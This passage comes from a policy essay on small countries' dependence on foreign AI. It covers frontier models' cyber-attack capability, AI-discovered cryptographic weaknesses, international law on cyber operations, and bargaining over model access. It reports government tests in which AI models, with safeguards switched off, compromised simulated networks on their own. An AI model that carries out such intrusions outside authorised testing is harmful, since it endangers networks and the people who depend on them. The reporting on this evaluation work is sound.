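Countries without early access can expect open-weight models with similar capabilities later, but attackers can download them too. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from a gap of six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

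A delay in getting a new AI model could leave a country exposed to attack for longer. Suppose a country needs five months after getting the model to find and repair the flaws in its own systems, and attackers get an equally good open-weight model either four or seven months after the first model's launch. The country is exposed from the day attackers get their model until it finishes its repairs.

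| When the country gets the model | Exposure if attackers get one after 4 months | Exposure if attackers get one after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1 month | None |
| Two months after launch | 3 months | None |
| At the same time as attackers | 5 months | 5 months |

A longer gap between closed and open models protects countries with early access but not others. The calculation is also optimistic, because a powerful state may have its own advanced models or use American ones under false pretences, which would expose every country sooner.

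The models improve a great deal in seven months. In April, AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, without human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra did so 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168. AISI ran those tests in November, so a defender whose tools were seven months behind would have had roughly the capabilities Mythos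 had in April.

The test does not show that anyone with an OpenAI account can break into a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

The price may matter more to smaller countries than the success rate. Almost any government can afford $168 to have a model attack its own network and report the weaknesses. But the government needs a supplier that will relax the model's safeguards, so its security depends on permission from a foreign company, and perhaps from that company's government.

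How much harm will follow is less certain. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI favours attackers because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. In Estonia, Raieste and colleagues similarly argue that defenders still have to act lawfully and reliably while attacks become cheaper. They add that attackers now often exploit a flaw within days, and sometimes hours, of its becoming public, which leaves little time to install a fix. But Martin notes that by late September software makers had issued fixes at record rates, and no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

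### Who hears about a weakness first

Governments close to the AI companies can also learn earlier what the models have found. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and confirms who sent them. The researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

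The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC then heard from its American partner through classified channels. The public, and probably most governments, learned on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

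The companies published their own statement three days later. They did not name any algorithms, and they withheld the methods and exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how long Washington's head start lasted. It is also not public whether other allies received a private briefing.

Mixed messages that week left even experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. When journalists asked the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, why the details were secret, he said such questions were "for NSA".

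Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security". His assessment is less reassuring for foreign ministries than for bank customers, because a ministry's most capable opponents are other states' intelligence services. The NSA, which both defends American networks and spies on foreign ones, now knows of a weakness that most foreign governments cannot identify. There is no public evidence that the agency has exploited it.

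Any government can still start replacing its older cryptography without knowing what is wrong with it. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA has also published guidance on which older methods to remove from sensitive American systems.

A government without inside knowledge will find it harder to decide how urgently to replace its systems, or which to replace first. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, have moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC has kept its 2030 deadline for the most important British systems. The government has to choose which of these examples to follow.

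Relying on large providers also has an advantage here. Whitehouse said people who use reputable online services and devices that update automatically will get the new protection without doing anything. For most smaller countries, those services are largely foreign. A ministry that maintains an old system itself will need a separate project to replace it.

### Rival suppliers and the cost of switching

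No company has kept a lead in cybersecurity for long. Within weeks of the Mythos launch, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A country that Anthropic turned away could hope to buy from OpenAI instead, and its result in the calculation above would then be close to that of the country that waited two months.

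Competition between American companies gives less protection against the American government. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report that the NSA's oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime". The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several models. If Washington decides which models can be exported, a second American supplier helps only if Washington approves its models.

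Prices are also falling quickly. In the AISI test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61 percent lower than the $429 for its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. If suppliers are willing to sell to it, a country that can't afford a model this year can probably afford an equally good one soon.

The argument that customers can simply switch is good for some uses and poor for others. The switching times below are rough estimates that assume an organisation has competent staff and a suitable replacement.

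| Use | What the customer has to do | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Translating, summarising or drafting | Choose another model | Hours |
| Help with programming | Change settings and learn the new model's habits | Hours to days |
| An automated assistant connected to internal systems | Rewrite its instructions, reconnect it and test it | Weeks |
| A model adapted to the customer's records | Repeat the adaptation, if the customer kept the data | Weeks to months |
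| Decisions about credit, benefits or medical care | Check accuracy and fairness again, sometimes with a regulator | Months |
| Finding flaws with a restricted model | Wait for a rival or an open-weight model to catch up | Weeks to seven months |

Changing AI models is usually easier than changing cloud providers. PrivatBank's move to Amazon's cloud took up to 45 days, even though the threat of Russian missiles made it urgent. Someone who uses AI to draft letters can switch models within a few hours.

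An organisation may also be unable to manage while it waits for a replacement. A benefits office that has used a model to assess claims for five years may no longer have enough staff who can assess them without it. It would then face a backlog from the first day of a cut-off, even if a replacement took only a few weeks to test. Dependence on foreign AI will therefore grow as governments move from using it to draft letters to using it to automate decisions, even if the number of suppliers stays the same.

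## What sovereignty means here

Writers on digital dependence use "sovereignty" both for a government's legal powers and for its ability to keep systems running. A government that has automated its benefits decisions with a foreign AI model still has all its legal powers, so it can regulate the model, tax the provider or ban both. But it can't keep the model running if the provider withdraws it.

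Legal sovereignty is a right that a state holds against other states. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Schmitt and Vihul, 2017) quotes the classic definition, which an arbitrator gave in a dispute over a Pacific island: the right to carry out the functions of a state in a territory "to the exclusion of any other State". Digital sovereignty is a state's practical ability to control how its digital systems work and whether they keep working.

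A country can have legal sovereignty without practical control over its own systems, or the reverse. Bulgaria's legal sovereignty was never in doubt during the five years in which hackers copied its cabinet papers. Taiwan is close to the opposite case. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it runs its own public services and makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Legal rights do not keep servers running, but they affect which acts a victim can call unlawful and how it may respond.

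### The rules on cyber operations

By 2015 the United States, Russia and China had all accepted that the United Nations Charter applies to cyber operations, but governments still disagree about which of them it forbids.

The Charter bans the use of force against other states, and most governments judge a cyber operation by its effects. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in the first ministerial statement of the British view that crashing planes by hacking air traffic control is as unlawful as crashing them by bombing the control tower (*Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, 2018). France accepts that an operation with no physical effects might also count as force, for instance if it compromised military systems (Cyber Law Toolkit, *National position of France (2019)*). Only the gravest uses of force are "armed attacks", which entitle the victim to use force in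 self-defence.

A separate rule forbids intervention in another state's affairs. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice (1986) held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion on matters each state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Hacking the computers that count votes would break this rule, but criticising a candidate would not.

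Governments differ on how much pressure amounts to coercion. Braverman, a later attorney general, set out the British view in *International Law in Future Frontiers* (2022). She argued that depriving a state of control over such a matter can be coercive even if nobody can name a specific thing the state was forced to do. The African Union defines coercion as a policy "designed to impose restraints on the will of a foreign State", and its definition includes threats and failed attempts.

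Most hostile cyber operations are neither violent nor clearly coercive, so their legality depends on whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a cyber operation can break. Britain says it is not. Wright called sovereignty fundamental to the international system but denied that it creates a further ban on entering foreign networks. Braverman added that a prohibition must be clearly established in law, and that legitimate online activity crosses borders millions of times a second.

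France takes the opposite view and considers any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems a breach of its sovereignty. The African Union goes further and declares any unauthorised access by a state to computers in another state unlawful, however little harm it does. Its Peace and Security Council adopted this common position unanimously in January 2024, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*. In the text reproduced in Cyber Law Toolkit's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, the Union argues that because states' technical abilities are so unequal, a rule that tolerated minor break-ins would mainly benefit the most powerful states.

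The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) takes a middle position. It was written by 19 legal experts and does not bind any government. Its Rule 4 forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The experts agreed that an operation does this if it causes physical damage or a failure that needs physical repair, such as replacing hard drives, or if it interferes with the work of government, such as collecting taxes or holding elections. They could not agree about milder disruption.

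According to Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024), only France, Switzerland and Iran had previously treated every break-in to a country's computer systems as a violation of its sovereignty, and the African Union's position added its 55 member states. Most other governments that had taken a position, including the United States and Germany, counted a break-in as a violation only if it caused some harm. The 2022 attack on Albania, which Iran denies carrying out, was unlawful by Iran's own standard.

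Past rulings count against the British view. Schmitt and Vihul, who directed and edited the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, cite the Corfu Channel case of 1949. The Royal Navy had swept mines in Albanian waters without permission, and the International Court of Justice found that this violated Albania's sovereignty, without calling it force or intervention. In 1986 the Court also held that flying over Nicaragua without permission infringed its sovereignty. Britain could reply that ships and aircraft physically enter a country and hackers usually do not. That difference is a better argument for requiring some harm before a break-in counts as unlawful than for denying that the rule exists.

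### Why espionage is different

Copying documents breaks nothing and does not force a government to do anything, so espionage is normally neither force nor intervention. Nearly every state spies and also punishes foreign spies. Schmitt and Vihul conclude that international law prohibits some methods of espionage, such as damaging a computer to hide the evidence, but not espionage itself. On this view, whoever copied Bulgaria's documents may have broken only Bulgarian criminal law.

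The African Union's position makes no exception for harmless spying. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) welcomes this and argues that the case for treating espionage as lawful has become very hard to defend. That may be too optimistic, because states make customary law partly by what they do, and there is little sign that they are spying less.

The operation in Palau, which ESET thinks was meant to help Chinese police, may be a clearer violation of sovereignty than the theft of Bulgaria's papers, although it probably did less harm. Schmitt and Vihul count law enforcement on another state's territory as a violation of its sovereignty, and the African Union forbids it even when it does no damage. If ESET is right and Palau had not agreed, China was doing work that belonged to Palau's police. On the British view, the operation would be unlawful only if it also coerced Palau.

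### Attacks on public services and blackouts

An attack that shuts down public services is probably not a use of force if engineers can restore everything from backups. It is more likely to be unlawful intervention. Braverman's examples of such intervention include stopping hospital computers and disrupting a state's ability to collect taxes. The attack on Albania was likely meant to punish the government for sheltering an Iranian opposition group, a decision every state is free to make. The attack also interfered with the work of government, so it would violate sovereignty under the *Tallinn Manual*'s test as well as the French and African ones.

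None of this applies directly to Costa Rica, because its attackers were criminals. A state is responsible for a gang's attack only if it directed or controlled the gang. But the African Union and France also say that states must not knowingly let others use their territory for such attacks. Costa Rica could have accused Russia of breaking this rule if it had evidence that the Russian government knew what Conti was doing and could have stopped it.

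A blackout is harder to judge when there is no raid. In Cyber Law Toolkit's hypothetical *Scenario 03*, an intelligence service hides remote-control equipment in computers bought for another country's grid. The service then cuts power to tens of thousands of homes, some for days, without injuring anyone or breaking anything. The analysis doubts that this is a use of force and finds intervention only if the attacker wanted to change the victim's policies. It calls the sovereignty question controversial. It also finds no separate rule protecting critical infrastructure, because a 2015 UN report says only that states "should" not damage it. Braverman went further and listed cutting power to homes and hospitals as an example of what the intervention rule could prohibit.

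Whether hackers or bullets cut the power in Caracas makes little legal difference, because the blackout supported a raid that was itself a use of force. France says cyberattacks coordinated with a physical armed attack can count as part of that attack.

The remaining legal question is whether the United States had a valid justification. Just Security expected it to rely partly on self-defence against drug trafficking. That argument is weak because the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that even supplying weapons to rebels in another country is not an armed attack. The Just Security analysis, which Schmitt co-wrote, called the operation a "severe breach of foundational principles of international law", as quoted in the Strauss Center's *The Legal Implications of U.S. Military Operations in Venezuela* (2026). The University of Navarra's *States as protectors and violators of human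 rights* reports that the UN Security Council was deeply divided when it met two days after the raid, and the United States can veto the Council's resolutions. Although Venezuela had a strong legal case, it had no practical means of stopping the raid.

### What victims have done

A state can always respond to a hostile operation with unfriendly but lawful acts, which lawyers call retorsion. For example, it can expel diplomats or impose sanctions without proving that anyone broke international law.

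If another state did break the law, the victim may also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts meant to make the attacker stop, such as disabling a server in the attacker's country. Countermeasures must be proportionate and avoid force. They may be directed only at the state responsible, so the victim has to be confident that it knows which state that is. The dispute about sovereignty therefore affects when a state may take countermeasures. On the British view, it has no right to take them if its networks were entered without coercion.

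Wright pointed out that a legal framework "is not the same as having the practical capacity to act", and many smaller countries lack that capacity. France says that other states may not take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. Under the 1986 judgment, only El Salvador and the other alleged victims, not the United States, could have taken countermeasures against Nicaragua's interference. This limit protects small countries from powerful states that claim to be helping a neighbour, but it also leaves the weakest victims of cyberattacks to take any countermeasures themselves. Braverman suggested that states consider how the law could allow collective responses. The African Union has reserved its position on countermeasures.

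Albania chose retorsion, which showed that it would not give in but did not stop the attacks. On 7 September 2022 it broke off diplomatic relations with Iran and gave the embassy's staff 24 hours to leave. Two days later the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. That same week hackers attacked the system Albania uses to record border crossings, and Albania blamed Iran again. In December 2023 a group that the United States links to Iran attacked Albania's parliament.

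Estonia's direct response in 2007 was even less successful. It asked Russia to help investigate suspects on Russian territory, and Russia refused. Estonia gained more from its allies, who backed its proposal for CCDCOE, the cyber defence centre in Tallinn. The centre opened in 2008 and later brought together the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual*. Costa Rica had no state to retaliate against, but the US promised it 25 million dollars to improve its defences. In these cases, help from allies did more for the victims than retaliation.

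### An order to stop serving foreigners

A supplier state can order a company under its jurisdiction to stop serving foreigners without using force or breaking into anyone's network. The French position is about cyberattacks, but its wording could also cover such an order. It mentions "any effects produced on French territory by digital means" by people acting on a state's instructions, and an American company that switched off a model in France on Washington's orders would fit those words. Reading it that broadly, however, would make many ordinary sanctions unlawful.

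The *Nicaragua* case is the main authority on whether an order of this kind is intervention. In the 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. It also stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 percent and, on 1 May 1985, banned trade with the country. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of the economic measures were lawful on their own but argued that together they were a form of intervention.

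The International Court of Justice rejected this in one sentence, saying it was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach of the rule. It later added that a state need not keep trading for longer than it wants to unless a treaty or other legal obligation requires it. It also found that Washington had supported the contras to coerce Nicaragua's government, and that this support was unlawful intervention. The embargo was part of the same campaign, so the Court appears to have distinguished the two by method, but it did not explain why arming rebels is coercion in law and refusing to trade is not.

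There are reasons to treat essential digital services differently from sugar. Nicaragua could look for other buyers, but a hospital that loses its records system needs a replacement within hours. The effect on patients is also the same whether a foreign hacker or a foreign supplier stops the system, and Braverman considers the hacker's act unlawful. The African Union says that intervention can use "economic, or any other means", which could cover a cut-off meant to change a country's policy.

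Braverman's speech, however, only weakly supports this argument. Her examples concern covert cyber operations, and she lists economic sanctions among the responses that are always available. Smaller states also benefit from the freedom to stop trading. Estonia and Poland take part in EU sanctions meant to pressure Russia, and a general ban on economic coercion could make those unlawful too. A narrower rule protecting hospitals and similar services would be easier to defend, but states show little sign of having accepted one.

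The June 2026 order would probably pass even the African Union's test, because it came with no demand on any foreign government. An order to withdraw hospital software until a country changed its tax laws would support the argument much better.

| Act | Use of force? | Unlawful intervention? | Breach of sovereignty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers shut down public services | Probably not, unless they cause serious physical damage | Likely, if they coerce the government | Yes for France and the African Union, and for the Tallinn experts if it disrupts government work; Britain recognises no such rule |
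| A blackout supports a military raid | Yes, as part of the raid | Yes, if the raid has no legal justification | Yes, if the raid has no legal justification |
| A supplier state orders its own company to stop serving foreigners | No | Not under the *Nicaragua* ruling; arguable if the aim is to coerce | Probably not |

A supplier state has a weaker legal case when it gives orders to companies outside its territory. *Out of Control* argues that some US export rules covering goods made abroad with American technology probably violate international law, or soon will. Part of its evidence is that Washington agreed to limit one set of rules in return for economic concessions, which makes it harder to claim that national security required them. This objection hardly applies to Anthropic, an American company that runs its own models. It would be stronger if Washington banned a Korean company from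 offering a Korean model because the company had trained it on American chips.

An order that is lawful under international law may still break the supplier country's own law. Anthropic might have relied on an exception for widely published software, according to the Harvard Law Review. But foreign governments cannot count on an American company to bring that case for them.

### Treaties and contracts

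Cutting off the foreign services a country depends on may be the most reliable way to put pressure on it, and may also be lawful. A cut-off avoids most of the difficulties that make hacking a poor means of coercion, and it is less likely than hacking to break a general rule of international law. But treaties and contracts can limit a supplier state's freedom to order one.

Nicaragua lost its argument about intervention but won under a 1956 treaty with the United States, which guaranteed freedom of commerce between the two countries and required a year's notice before either could end the treaty. Washington gave notice on the day it announced the embargo. According to the Court's summary, it voted twelve to three that the attacks on Nicaragua and the embargo undermined the treaty's purpose, but it did not find the same of the sugar cut or the end of aid.

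The treaty also allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The judges held that the United States could not decide alone what was necessary, and they found no evidence that Nicaragua's long-standing policies had suddenly become a threat in May 1985. A similar treaty covering digital services could give a country a year to find a substitute, far more than the 90 days the slower country needed in the earlier example.

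Few countries can count on that much protection. The World Trade Organization (WTO) generally restricts bans on exporting goods, but its agreement on services mainly protects companies that want to sell abroad, not foreign customers who want to keep buying. The WTO's goods and services agreements both let a government take security measures that it "considers necessary" in an emergency. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges can check whether an emergency exists, but the WTO's appeal body stopped working later that year, so a government that loses can block a ruling by appealing.

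A supplier state can also leave a treaty. In 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to stop its sanctions from blocking Iran's access to medicines, food, and the parts and services needed for aircraft safety. The order is a useful precedent for protecting essential services, but it relied on a 1955 treaty, and the United States announced the same day that it was ending that treaty. The United States had also refused to accept the *Nicaragua* judgment. It never paid compensation, and a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

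Contracts usually offer less protection than treaties. Cloud and AI providers commonly reserve the right to suspend a service when the law requires it, and many legal systems excuse a company that cannot perform a contract because of a government order. The customer may then get a refund but not the service. A ministry can negotiate for advance notice and the return of its data, but the provider may have to break those promises if its government orders an immediate cut-off.

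A customer's own courts can help if the supplier does business in the country. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's German branch after the United States renewed sanctions on Iran. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a European law against obeying those sanctions could make the cancellation invalid, unless keeping the customer would cause the company disproportionate losses. Telekom Deutschland was a German company, subject to German courts. A small country would have much more trouble enforcing such a ruling against an AI provider with no offices or assets there.

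## Bargaining with a trading partner that supplies the technology

If no treaty or court can keep a foreign service running, a government has to bargain for continued access. It can seldom bargain about technology alone, because the supplier state is often also a large export market or a military ally, and the United States is both for most European countries.

A trading partner that supplies a country's technology can respond to a dispute over one issue with pressure on another. Brookings recounts that in February 2025, President Trump told officials to develop tariffs and "other responsive actions" against foreign rules for American companies. A country that regulates search engines may therefore risk tariffs on its car exports. An article in IPS Journal, a European politics magazine, argues that the risk to carmakers and drug companies has already narrowed the EU's choices in digital policy.

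The risk of losing access to foreign technology can lead a government to drop a policy even if the supplier state has made no threat and may never have considered a cut-off. In the earlier example, a 180-day cut-off costs country A $80 million and country B, which needs longer to find a substitute, $216 million. Suppose each is considering a tax on foreign technology companies that would raise $20 million, and each believes the tax would increase the chance of such a cut-off by 10 percentage points. The expected cost of that added risk is $8 million for A and $21.6 million for B, so A goes ahead with the tax and B drops it.

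### Evidence of a threat

Unspoken threats leave no record, so it is easy to suspect them without evidence. The EU's security research institute (EUISS, 2025) writes that Trump has exploited European dependencies in his trade war, but its examples are tariff threats and campaigns against taxes on technology companies. The US government could have done both even if Europe did not depend on American software.

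Better evidence would be an official statement tying access to a demand, or a service that stops when a government refuses a demand and resumes when it agrees. The clearest statement came from Trump, who posted in August 2025 that countries would face extra tariffs and limits on exports of American "Highly Protected Technology and Chips" unless they removed their digital taxes and regulations. He made no exception for allies. However, a social media post is weaker evidence of intent than an actual restriction because it is so easy to make.

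During trade talks with China in May 2025, the US Commerce Department told the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling it to Chinese customers without a licence. US officials linked the measure to China's delays in exporting rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and lifted it in July as part of a deal. China is a rival with strong bargaining power of its own, so the case is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a small ally.

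Ukraine's experience is closer to that situation. In February 2025, Reuters reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine rejected a deal on its minerals. Elon Musk denied this. In early March, Washington suspended military aid and intelligence sharing. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had also suspended Ukraine's access to an American image service. On 11 March, Ukraine said it would accept a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States ended the suspension the same day.

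The suspension is good evidence that Washington will withdraw digital services from a friendly country to influence its decisions. But the services were military, and the weapons deliveries that stopped at the same time probably mattered more than the satellite images. The case does not show that Washington would cut off civilian services, such as a hospital's software, in a dispute over a tax.

In June 2026, the European Commission was about to publish plans to reduce dependence on foreign technology, but was careful not to endanger its trade deal with Washington or seem to single out American companies, according to an article republished by WITA, a Washington trade association. This caution is hard to interpret because either fear of tariffs or fear of losing technology would explain it.

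### The G7 and the "trusted partners" idea

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was still in force. On the first day, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether France and others had asked Trump to restore access, President Emmanuel Macron said he had made a forceful case (Newsday, 2026).

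The main proposal was to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to three diplomats cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). The partners could be countries or companies (The National, 2026). Supporters presented the plan as a way to strengthen cyber defences against China. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted wider access, saying that the technology's potential "should be available for all countries". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, attended as a guest, but most smaller countries were not represented.

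A scheme like this would help the countries that Washington chose. It would also give Washington more leverage over them, since it could later remove them from the list of trusted partners.

The summit ended with a pledge of closer coordination, and Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron expected results within weeks. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, but it did so after negotiating with Anthropic about its safeguards, so the timing is weak evidence that European diplomacy achieved anything. In October, Reiners wrote that American controls on the most advanced models had only tightened since the summit.

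### Joining Pax Silica without a guarantee

The EU had a second opportunity to bargain that month, when it considered joining Pax Silica, a US-led group launched in December 2025. The group coordinates supplies of chips, minerals and other AI inputs and aims to reduce reliance on China. France had resisted joining, and The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France called the pact colonisation. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were in favour. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports that the Commission assured member states that the declaration was not legally binding.

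According to Reiners, France dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on chip-making machines. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. He mainly wanted a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and AI models, but Reiners reports that he returned without even an informal one.

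The Commission announced its signature of the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, 13 days into the ban (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). It could have delayed signing until the ban ended. The EU had already said in its 2025 trade deal that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, while Washington promised only to try to ease such exports once Europe had matching security rules. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) also criticises the EU for joining without a prior debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment.

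Membership has not protected others from new restrictions either. On 15 November, ten countries, including Singapore, India and Qatar, signed a wider Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco, agreeing to work together against economic coercion and supply interruptions. The declaration sets up working groups but no common list of controlled technology, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on the Financial Times. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries had objected to the declaration's vague definitions and the risk to their freedom to regulate.

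On the day Singapore joined a pact on secure supply chains, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a new rule on advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence to send these chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, because of fears that they will end up in China. Transactions with qualifying American-headquartered users are exempt, but Singapore's own companies can receive the chips only under a licence.

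Qatar did better. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 23 November 2026) sets out an agreement to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's new term for AI.) It mentions the deal alongside an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes Qatari investment in the United States.

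The EU has no promise like Qatar's, with a number and a date. But Qatar's promise of "up to 300,000" chips sets no minimum, and only a third of the chips are for its national AI company. The rest are for data centres in Qatar that American companies will operate, and the US government could order those companies to stop serving Qatari customers.

A country that cannot get guaranteed access could ask for guaranteed notice. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* cites suggestions that American cloud services could keep running for at least six months after a cut-off order, which would leave time for diplomacy. Country B needs 90 days to find a substitute, so six months' notice would let it do so before the service stopped. A provider could guarantee this notice only if its government agreed not to override the promise, and in June the U.S. government gave Anthropic only hours of notice.

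### Washington's case

In a cable dated 16 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats how to answer foreign fears. Reuters saw the cable, and The Jerusalem Post published the Reuters report as *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. Rubio denied in the cable that a pause on "narrow uses" or a 30-day test before release amounts to a kill switch, and added, "There is no government 'magic button.'" He told diplomats to promote American AI as the best available and to describe building rival systems as a waste of time and money.

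The denial is literally accurate, because the government cannot switch off a model itself and has to order a company to do it. For a customer abroad, that extra step made a difference of about five hours in June. The order also stopped all use of two models, so it is hard to describe as a pause on narrow uses.

The cable defines "digital sovereignty" as efforts to restrict American companies' access to foreign markets, make them store data locally, charge them network fees or subject them to local rules on content. Some governments do use the term to justify protecting their own companies. But a ministry that keeps a backup on its own servers does not restrict trade, and the June order gave it a reason to want one. *How Trump's Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty* (Görgen, 2026) describes a cable of 18 February in which Rubio had already opposed data-storage laws, so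 the American campaign began before the argument over Anthropic.

The fullest defence of the American position is *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, an essay by Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica. Helberg imagines forty governments each paying for a national cloud and a national AI model. He argues that most of their markets would be too small to support even one, and that American companies would have moved on by the time these governments had copied last year's technology. He prefers "innovation sovereignty", the ability to create something that others need. He gives the example of 5G, where the United States had no big maker of mobile network equipment, so it bought from trusted allies and concentrated on the software and services that run over the network.

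Helberg is probably right that most countries would waste money building a complete AI industry. Tanner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without sharing his politics. The comparison with 5G is weaker, because the United States could choose between Nordic and South Korean suppliers whose governments could not realistically have threatened it. Estonia and Morocco are in a very different position when they buy AI from the United States.

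A country benefits from specialising only while the trade continues. Helberg's essay is about the cost of duplication and, as Reiners observes, does not address why Europeans want alternatives. A government could accept everything Helberg says about efficiency and still fund some alternatives in case the trade stops.

The United States has reason to reassure its customers. Reiners notes that in 2025 the administration loosened controls on sales of Nvidia's chips to China because it feared that strict limits would give the market to the Chinese company Huawei. The same reasoning applies to allies, because they can also buy from other suppliers.

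### What smaller partners can withhold

The EU's best-known source of leverage is ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. At the G7, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen appealed to this kind of mutual reliance, telling the leaders, "We use each other's trusted technology," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*.

ASML gives Europe limited leverage in a crisis. Losing access to an AI model hurts its users the same day, while chip factories could keep using the ASML machines they already have for months or longer. A ban on new machines would also hurt Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers, which have no dispute with Europe, among the first. The United States could retaliate because ASML needs American parts, including light sources that its subsidiary makes in San Diego. The Dutch government, not the EU, decides on the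 export licences.

The United States is trying to use the same leverage. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended Europe's own export controls against an American bill that could restrict ASML's sales to China (Euronews, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*, 2026). Five months earlier, France had accepted an informal assurance on this subject from the State Department, but such an assurance does not bind Congress.

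Access to the EU's market may be the more practical source of leverage, because losing it would hurt American companies immediately. The law firm Steptoe describes European technology rules as partly a way to keep leverage if trade talks fail. A 2023 EU law also allows the bloc to respond to economic coercion by restricting a foreign country's services or excluding its companies from public contracts. Using these powers would hurt European customers too, particularly those who cannot replace the services they lose.

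India can also offer a huge market, but a country with 2 million people needs to offer something scarcer. Mineral deposits, the usual suggestion, give a country little influence until somebody mines and refines them, and China refines most of the world's rare earths. Cheap energy and land for data centres are easier to offer, as the Gulf states have done. The host gains some power once a foreign company has built a data centre, because the company cannot take the building away, but the company's government can still stop new chips from arriving.

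Smaller partners can also pool their resources. On 30 October 2026, Canada and the EU launched an "Alliance for the Future". In their *Joint Statement* (2026), they agree to work together on AI infrastructure, including "trusted and sovereign cloud", models and software. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) adds that Canadian researchers and businesses will get access to JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. Canada is also to become the EU's first "Associate Member", though the two sides have yet to decide what that means.

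The alliance gives each side another partner, but for now it does little to replace American technology. JUPITER itself runs on about 24,000 Nvidia processors, less than a tenth of the number Washington may authorise for Qatar. The alliance's immediate value in bargaining is political, since Washington would find it harder to pressure Canada if the EU were likely to respond as well.

### Denmark and Greenland

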